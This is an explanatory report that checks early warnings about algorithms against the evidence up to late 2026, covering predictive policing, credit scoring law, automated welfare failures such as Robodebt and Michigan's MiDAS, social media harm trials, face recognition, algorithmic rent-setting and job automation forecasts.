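A simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016) supports Morozov's fear that predictive policing would learn bias from police records. They ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police at black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although surveys suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol replied that it didn't predict drug crimes. Records of the crimes it did predict, such as burglary, depend more on victims' reports and less on where officers choose to look, so the simulation is stronger evidence of a danger in the method than of a fault in PredPol's product.

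There is also little evidence that such software works. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that patrols guided by the program reduced crime by 7.4 percent on average, while patrols guided by human analysts had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing cost.

Chicago police scored individuals instead of places. They listed the people they thought most likely to be involved in gun violence, based largely on whether police had arrested them alongside someone who was later murdered. In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), RAND Corporation researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated a 2013 version of the list, which had 426 names. The people on it were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting than a comparison group, so the list hadn't protected them.

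They were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city had presented the list partly as a way to save lives, but officers had received little guidance on what to do with it, and the researchers suspected that some used it to look for suspects after a crime. Later versions scored hundreds of thousands of people, and Chicago abandoned the programme in 2019.

### Asking why

European law gives people some protection against decisions that a program makes alone. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, said the law didn't cover its scores because it only supplied them and the bank made the decision. But if the bank simply followed the score, nobody would be answerable for the decision. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

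A second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the same court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be, which is similar to a proposal by Citron and Pasquale. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

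The EU's AI Act is meant to go further by requiring checks before anyone complains. Its "high-risk" category covers credit scoring, hiring software and many police tools, but those rules were delayed in 2026, partly because the technical standards companies are supposed to follow are late. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of these systems and that the delay only gave the EU more time. Since February 2025, the act has banned predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on a profile or their personality.

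The United States is relying more on lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him. One Workday tool compares an applicant's skills with the job and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley sued Workday as an "agent" of the employers, and the judge let the claims proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). If that theory succeeds, a software company could be liable for decisions made by thousands of its customers.

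More than 15,000 people have since joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that for most of them there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that applicants described the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not, which is a stronger point in Workday's favour. The applicants' expert also gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

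Workday may well be right that many of these people never received a score, but an applicant can hardly prove otherwise when only the employer and the software company know which features were turned on. Citron and Pasquale described this problem, and it remains even if the software turns out to be fair.

Legal protection in the United States has also weakened for reasons unrelated to software. Under "disparate impact" law, people can challenge a practice that harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it, which makes the law well suited to challenging decisions made by programs. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using that theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue.

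### Verdict

The complaint about errors in credit reports was justified. The best American study found mistakes serious enough to raise borrowing costs for about one person in twenty. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that credit scores are largely arbitrary, because they predict default, though less well for some groups.

The warning about bias partly came true. Bias in the hospital score is well established. The gaps in mortgage pricing are real, but they also exist at traditional lenders. COMPAS made unequal errors, but whether that was unfair depends on which kind of equality matters most. The critics were right that discrimination can get into a score through old data. They said less about whether human judges and loan officers were any better, and in New York a program could probably have done better than the judges.

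Morozov's warning about police software also came partly true. Chicago's list did not protect the people on it and coincided with more arrests, but the evidence of racial bias in PredPol itself is weaker. The question is unresolved for hiring, because no court or independent researcher has yet shown what Workday's tools did to applicants.

Citron and Pasquale were right that scores were secret and hard to appeal, and in the United States that is still mostly true. Europeans gained real rights in 2023 and 2025, about a decade after the warning, but it is too early to say how many wrong decisions those rights will reverse.

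## Did automated government decisions harm people on a large scale?

Someone who loses unemployment pay or health cover because of an automated government decision has nowhere else to apply, whereas a borrower with a bad credit score can try another lender. The government may also take what it says the person owes from their wages.

Citron wrote about failures of this kind before most other critics did. The worst example in *Technological Due Process* was Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of an income limit that was not in any law. Newspapers reported the problem, but the state took about two years to fix it. Other errors favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps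 to students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in total.

Citron blamed much of this on the way programmers turn law into code. Federal law limits some unemployed adults to three months of food stamps but makes six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions. A programmer might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. That changes the rule for everybody, although no legislature has voted on the new version and the public can't read it. People who lose their benefits then get notices that don't explain the decision, so they can't tell what to dispute.

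She also doubted that staff checks would help much. Staff in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed the computer's decisions, but vast numbers were still wrong. She attributed this to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared it with what they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits.

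Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits until the end of June, and truthfully reports no income. The program divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight from January to June | What happened | What the program assumed |
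|---|---|---|
| Her earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the imaginary overpayments add up to A$5,850. Averaging would have worked for someone with the same pay all year, but many people on benefits don't have a steady income. An expert who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry noted in The Conversation that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

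The government asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't supply enough information, it decided they owed the money, which it could then take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

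Robodebt's error rate is hard to determine. The government has admitted that averaging alone was not a proper legal basis for a debt, so every debt based only on averaging was legally wrong. Some people with these debts may have been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show which ones.

The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission, the official inquiry into the scheme. The government still continued it for almost three more years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, but the inquiry then found new evidence about what officials had known, and the victims' lawyers reopened the case.

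In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The judge said there were many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, says the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, though most of that seems to be cancelled debts.

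### Michigan's fraud program

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

MiDAS used averaging too, but over three months rather than a year. If someone worked in January and claimed benefits in March, the system could count part of the January pay as undeclared March income. It then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account, with ten days to reply. Many people had found work by then and no longer checked their accounts.

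According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of deliberate fraud. Certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person said the mistake was unintentional. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so a person who had received $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties.

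Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency billed Grant Bauserman for $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In September 2015, the agency accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had hidden nothing. It later returned the money.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. That comes to about 44,000 false findings in less than two years. People still quote a 93 percent error rate from Michigan Public's *State review* (December 2016), which covered only the fraud cases the state had checked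 by then.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The 85 percent is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for overpayments was lower. Still, the accusations caused much of the harm, because they multiplied what people owed and could appear in employers' background checks.

Michigan switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. It later refunded $20.8 million and passed a law requiring a person to take part in fraud decisions. A class action brought another $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Many other victims got nothing from it because, according to the State of Michigan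 (2022), the courts had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, well over a year after MiDAS started.

### The Dutch childcare scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a model that scored childcare benefit applications for risk, so that staff could examine the riskiest. Gilman reports that the model associated fraud with low incomes and ethnic minorities, partly because of data on whether applicants had a second nationality.

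The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and demanded thousands of euros from many of them. Most had made administrative mistakes or had attracted attention because of who they were. The accused parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into foster care, though the accusations may not have caused every removal.

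The model caused only part of this harm. Officials also pursued whole childminding agencies, so it is unclear how many of the affected parents were selected by the model. Until 2019, officials and the highest administrative court also held that a parent who had made even a small mistake might have to repay the entire benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims €30,000 each, but payments were slow.

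A year earlier, in February 2020, a court in The Hague had stopped another Dutch system, SyRI, which combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government wouldn't disclose how the model worked, so the court couldn't check whether it discriminated. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. It didn't find that SyRI had falsely accused anyone, so the ruling is evidence of the system's secrecy but doesn't show how much harm it did.

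Governments do face real fraud. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of the total paid. Organised criminals using stolen identities took much of this money, and a questionnaire about someone's wages would be unlikely to catch them.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. The city left out nationality and gender, consulted outside experts, and tested for bias before using the model. An early version wrongly flagged people with migrant backgrounds too often, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often and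 did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers, and Amsterdam abandoned it. The city's testing found the problem early, but the case suggests that good intentions and careful testing may not be enough to make such a model fair.

### What the failures had in common

Most of the damage came from very simple programs. Robodebt's central error came from simple division, and the court in the Cahoo case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Only the Dutch authority used a model that learned from data. In Australia and Michigan, anyone could have seen the flaw from a short description of the averaging, without inspecting any code.

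All three governments made citizens disprove an accusation. This made the programs look successful, because people who never saw the letter counted as owing money. In Michigan, penalties collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year. Gilman describes something similar in India, where programs recorded slum dwellers as car owners and thousands of living people as dead. These people lost food or pensions until they could prove the records wrong, and even then officials often trusted the computer instead.

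Officials also had plenty of warning. In November 2014, months before Robodebt began, Australia's social services department received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The legal magazine LSJ reports that there is no evidence it passed the advice on to the department developing the scheme. The government continued the scheme even after a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging.

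A lawyer at the Michigan agency said he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the US Department of Labor warned in September 2015 that an automated system could not make fraud findings, and the agency's director disputed the department's reading of the regulations. Dutch officials hid information about their system and misled parliament.

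### Was the software to blame?

Arguably, these were failures of law and policy, which the software only carried out. There is a lot of evidence for this. Witnesses from Michigan's agency testified that the agency alone controlled the rules in MiDAS, while the software company wrote the code. An outside consultant had recommended averaging for some cases but had also advised that an examiner review each decision, and the agency chose to let the computer decide without one.

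People who applied the same rules also did badly. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency said averaging caused 72 percent of that year's reversals in cases involving staff. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the head of the Robodebt inquiry wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

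But the software mattered too, because it made a bad policy cheap to apply to everyone. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) notes that under-resourced American agencies automated largely to contain costs. The agency that accused 40,000 people had just dismissed its investigators, so it could not have made those accusations by hand.

Automation also removed resistance from staff. Michigan's consultant had complained that they were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud because they thought the punishment too harsh, and had advised the agency to change that attitude. Even under the human review that the consultant proposed, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the program. So although the accusations were wrong because of policy, software explains much of why there were so many.

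Colorado was different. There the law was sound and the programmers got it wrong, so the software was more clearly at fault.

### Verdict

Citron's warning came true. Automated systems in Australia and Michigan led agencies to issue unlawful debts or false fraud findings to hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom lost homes, went bankrupt or died. The agencies applied new rules without public debate, sent notices that explained little, and trusted the results, as she had described. The Dutch scandal also fits later warnings that programs would discriminate.

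She was less accurate about who would be responsible. She worried most about programmers changing the law by accident, but in the biggest cases senior officials chose an unlawful rule or kept one after being told it was unlawful. She was also describing a problem that already existed, so she deserves more credit for recognising its importance than for predicting it.

These cases came to light because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often automated government decisions do harm. Some programs help people. One that Citron cites matches school rolls with benefit records and signs poor children up for free lunches without their parents having to apply.

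## Which harms did the critics miss or mistime?

None of the eleven early claims was about children, yet in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states up to $18 billion over harm to teenagers. A harm is easy to call "missed" in hindsight, so it is fairer to check whether anybody had described it before 2016 and how good the evidence is that it happened.

### Young people who couldn't stop scrolling

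The American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in 2011, and a year later Norwegian psychologists published a scale for measuring Facebook addiction. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) taught companies how to build products that people use out of habit. People were therefore already discussing depression and habitual use, but the best-known critics of algorithms wrote mainly about adults.

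Wider alarm came in 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge linked smartphones to worsening mental health among American teenagers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's own research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, though the figure covered only girls who already had such issues.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. But a small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If well-being fell by a full standard deviation for one teenager in 20 and didn't change for the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard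 deviations.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges to estimate its effect on students. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after the site arrived. This is better evidence of cause, but Facebook had no ranked feed when it began to spread through colleges. The researchers favour the explanation that students compared themselves unfavourably with each other, which doesn't require an algorithm.

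The evidence for compulsive use is stronger. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some people to use their phones less and gave others a tool to limit their own use. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. However, their participants were adults, and using an app more than one would like is different from becoming ill.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of American lawsuits over social media harms to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Federal law protects websites from liability for what users post, so her lawyers focused on the platforms' design, including infinite scroll and autoplay. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury had to decide whether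 her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, which is easier to prove than that it was the only cause. Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. Newsday (2026) reports that ten of the 12 jurors sided with Kaley, one more than she needed.

| Month in 2026 | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico jury finds that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms | $375 million |
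| March | Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million |
| August | New Mexico judge finds that Meta created a public nuisance | $567 million |
| August | Meta settles with nearly every state | Up to $18 billion |

In June, a judge rejected Meta and Google's bid to overturn the verdict in the Los Angeles trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It also plans to appeal the $567 million order in New Mexico, which includes $420 million for treatment. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the judge in that case found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations had contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm and eating disorders.

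A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict, so it did not show whether another jury would agree. Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs around the start of jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that the last defendant settled on 2 November.

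Meta's settlement with the states limits users under 18 to two hours a day, unless a parent agrees to lift the limit, and blocks them from midnight to 6 a.m. But teenagers will still get the ranked feed and autoplay unless they opt out. In ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, compared this to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) and The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026) report different totals, and the latter adds that Meta pays in full only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions.

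These cases don't resolve the scientific dispute, because Kaley's jury judged one person's history and companies settle for many reasons. A Meta safety executive told a Tennessee jury that she couldn't "rule out" addiction to Instagram but saw evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. These products have probably done serious harm to some young people, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

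### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred. Few people in Myanmar had been online before mobile phone service became cheap in about 2014, and many of those who then came online used little of the internet besides Facebook.

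People who knew Myanmar had warned Facebook years earlier. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the entrepreneur David Madden told staff at Facebook's headquarters in 2015 that the site risked playing the part radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Early that year, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. In November 2018, Facebook admitted it hadn't done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence.

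The algorithm's contribution is much less clear. Soldiers ran fake accounts and pages to spread propaganda, which they could have done on a site with no ranking. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's engagement ranking substantially amplified the hatred. The report drew partly on leaked documents, including one from 2019 in which staff called features such as recommendations "a significant part of why these types of speech flourish". That document was about Facebook in general, and nobody has measured how much difference the ranking made in Myanmar. The army had also driven out large numbers of Rohingya before Facebook existed, in 1978 and the early 1990s.

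Madden's warning deserves a lot of credit because he named Myanmar, Facebook and the kind of harm two years in advance. The famous critics missed this danger. Pariser feared that Facebook would hide other people's opinions, but the danger in Myanmar was that a hateful post would reach almost everyone.

### The wrong face

Police face recognition software compares a picture, often a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. Suppose it wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000. A search of 5 million driving licence photos will then return about 50 innocent people who all look like the suspect. If police put one of them in a photo line-up, a witness may well pick that person, so the identification adds little independent evidence.

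In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for stealing watches. Facial recognition software had matched a poor-quality image of the thief to an old licence photo of Williams. A security contractor who had seen only video of the theft then picked him from a line-up. Police held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States, and most of the victims were black.

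Eight is a minimum, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody knows the rate, since there is no full count of searches or of the arrests that follow them.

Researchers found the technical problem early. In *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), Klare and colleagues tested six programs and found them less accurate on people who were black, female or young. But few people outside the field connected such errors to ordinary police work until Georgetown University published *The Perpetual Line-Up* in October 2016. When the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs in 2019, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for black and Asian faces as for white ones, though the best programs had much smaller gaps. The general fear of biased police software came true here, but mostly through face recognition, which the best-known critics had not discussed.

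In 2024 Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.

### Landlords with the same adviser

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. Large landlords gave it private data on their leases, and the software used competitors' data to suggest what each should charge. ProPublica brought this to wide attention in October 2022. The US Justice Department sued in 2024, arguing that landlords were in effect using RealPage to share information they could not legally share directly to fix prices.

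The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke had described almost exactly this in *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion* (2015), which set out several ways software could help firms keep prices high. In their "hub and spoke" case, competitors all use the same company's pricing algorithm. In a more speculative case, separate programs learn by themselves that price wars are unprofitable, without any agreement between people.

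Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested the speculative version in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had simple learning programs set prices against each other repeatedly in a simulated market, without any way to communicate, and measured the result as

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit the programs earned, πN the profit under normal competition and πM the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. If competing firms would earn £100 and a monopoly £150, a Δ of 0.8 means the programs earned £140. In most of the experiments Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9. The programs had learned to punish a rival that cut its price, then gradually return to high prices. But learning this took them hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for any real shop.

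German petrol stations provided evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, by 28 percent according to an earlier version of the paper. If the software only helped each station understand its customers, a station should have gained by adopting it alone.

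In 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that rent-setting software cost American tenants an average of $70 a month in buildings that used it, while the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated about $25. RealPage, which sells such software, replied that landlords were free to reject its suggestions and that it often recommended lower rents. In November 2025 it agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to a settlement that stops it from using competing landlords' recent private data.

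Specialists accurately foresaw this harm before 2016. Its size is still uncertain, partly because rents also rose for other reasons, such as a housing shortage.

### A price for each customer

Personalised pricing means that one seller charges different people different amounts for the same product. In December 2012 The Wall Street Journal reported that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, offered the same stapler for $15.79 to one woman and $14.29 to another who lived a few miles away. The price seemed to depend mainly on how close each customer was to a rival's shop. Many people expected websites to soon work out the most each person would pay.

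For years researchers found only scattered examples of personalised pricing. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak et al., 2014) found personalised prices or search results on nine of 16 shopping and travel sites, but the effects were often limited to a few products or users. Personalised pricing is hard to detect because two shoppers can also see different prices due to stock, timing or a random test, and a company can hide a personal price inside a coupon.

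The FTC ordered companies that sell pricing tools to hand over documents. In January 2025 its staff reported that these companies worked with at least 250 clients, and that the tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. These findings show what sellers can do, but the staff did not establish how many customers had paid more.

In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which 437 volunteers checked prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price at the same shop at the same time, with gaps of up to 23 percent. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random and had not used personal data. If so, this was not personalised pricing, but some shoppers still paid more than others. Instacart ended its price tests within weeks.

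New York now requires many sellers to display a notice if an algorithm used a customer's personal data to set the price. Legislators in other states have proposed banning the practice. Early critics were right about the technology but expected it to spread at least ten years too soon, and there is still no evidence of widespread overcharging.

### The 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70 percent. They and a group of machine learning researchers first judged by hand whether computers could do 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on those judgements and official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job needs.

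Frey and Osborne estimated that nearly half of jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". People often quote this as a forecast that those jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs employers would cut, which also depends on wages, laws and what customers want. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated only 9 percent for the United States by looking at the tasks of individual workers, since people with the same job title do different things.

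American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, so the mass job losses that many people feared have not happened so far. Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs by automation risk also looks odd now. They gave heavy truck drivers a 79 percent chance of being automatable and writers about 4 percent, because they expected creative work to resist automation. AI systems now write competent prose and code, while people still drive nearly all trucks.

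There are some signs that the effects have started. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Other economists have blamed higher interest rates for part of this decline. The claim is unresolved, because its two decades run from 2013 to 2033 and the technology has improved far more in the past few years than in the first ten.

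### What the missed harms have in common

Very few of these harms surprised everyone. By 2015, paediatricians, entrepreneurs in Myanmar, face recognition researchers and competition lawyers had each described one of them, or an important part of one. Their warnings mostly stayed within their own fields or companies, while the famous books covered search results and share prices.

The famous critics also tended to imagine a program acting on one person at a time, such as Pariser's reader with a filtered page or Citron and Pasquale's borrower with a score. In the missed cases, much of the damage depended on what people did to each other through the software. Students compared themselves with classmates, soldiers posted propaganda, detectives treated a possible match as a suspect, and landlords followed the same adviser. In some of these cases, inspecting the code would have revealed little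 wrong with it.

However, the critics were right about secrecy. Much of the best evidence came from leaked files, court cases and government demands for documents, often years after the harm began.

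## How good were the warnings as forecasts?

The verdicts on the eleven early claims, from the evidence up to late 2026, are as follows.

| | Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personalised filters seal people off (Pariser) | Not borne out | Google showed opposing partisans similar sources, and Facebook's ranking removed only 5 to 8 percent of opposing stories |
| 2 | Personalisation changes how people think (Pariser) | Partly borne out | X's feed moved some opinions slightly, mainly by introducing new voices |
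| 3 | People get the same stuff over and over (Pariser) | Unresolved | Studies of podcasts, films and shopping point in different directions |
| 4 | One piece of code decides what most people watch (Slavin) | Partly borne out | Recommenders can concentrate demand, but they get credit for choices people would have made anyway |
| 5 | People can no longer read the programs they write (Slavin) | Partly borne out | Experts still argue about the Flash Crash, but investigators explained Knight's failure almost line by line |
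| 6 | Faster markets have worse crashes and lose liquidity under stress (Haldane) | Partly borne out | Liquidity did shrink under stress, but later flash crashes in US shares were less extreme |
| 7 | Fast traders rigged the market against investors (Lewis) | Partly borne out | They collect a small charge, far below the tens of billions he claimed |
| 8 | Secret scores are arbitrary and discriminatory (Citron and Pasquale) | Partly borne out | Costly credit file errors affected about one person in 20, but the scores do predict default |
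| 9 | Big data enables new discrimination (White House) | Partly borne out | Past inequality got into a hospital score, but online lenders were no worse than traditional ones |
| 10 | Secret police software hides bias (Morozov) | Partly borne out | Chicago's list did not protect the people on it, but evidence of racial bias in PredPol is weaker |
| 11 | Automated government decisions bypass legal safeguards (Citron) | Borne out | Agencies in Australia and Michigan wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people |

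Of the eleven claims, nine (82 percent) came at least partly true, including one (9 percent) that came fully true. A reader could quote the lower figure to dismiss the critics or the higher one to vindicate them, but neither is a good measure of forecasting skill, because "partly" covers both Lewis, whose number was several times too high, and Citron and Pasquale, who were right about a good deal.

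### Two surveys that come close to a test

None of the eleven claims can be given a Brier score, because none has both a stated probability and a clear outcome. The closest thing to scorable forecasts from the period is a pair of surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina. In each, technologists, academics and other interested people answered questions about a particular year.

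The earlier survey, held in late 2011, was about big data. Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012) reports that 53 percent of 1,021 respondents chose a future in which big data would be "a huge positive for society in nearly all respects" by 2020. Another 39 percent chose one in which it would be a big negative in nearly all respects.

Nobody can score this survey question properly. The negative option combined false confidence in predictions, misuse by powerful institutions and harm to minorities. All three had happened somewhere by 2020, in Robodebt and the hospital score for example, but that doesn't make big data bad in nearly all respects. Both options were probably wrong if read literally. Respondents couldn't choose a mixture, though a significant number said they expected one, and many who picked the positive future said it was more a hope than a prediction.

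The second survey, Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), asked a better question, which was whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of 1,896 respondents, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no.

American payrolls grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025, which supports the 52 percent who expected that automation would not destroy more jobs than it created. It doesn't prove them right, since a growing population and other industries could have added those jobs even if automation caused a net loss. The question also wasn't limited to the United States.

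Suppose the answer was no. As a single forecast by the whole group, the 48 percent has a Brier score of 0.48 × 0.48, or 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent. But if every respondent was certain, the 48 percent who said yes each get the maximum penalty of 1 and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.48. The respondents didn't give odds, so neither number is a real score. John Markoff, a technology reporter at The New York Times, complained that the survey had left out the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict".

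Pew Research Center and Elon University invited more than 12,000 people, but only 2,551 answered any of the eight questions. A third of those respondents gave their main interest in the internet as "other". Pew warned that the results describe only the people who replied.

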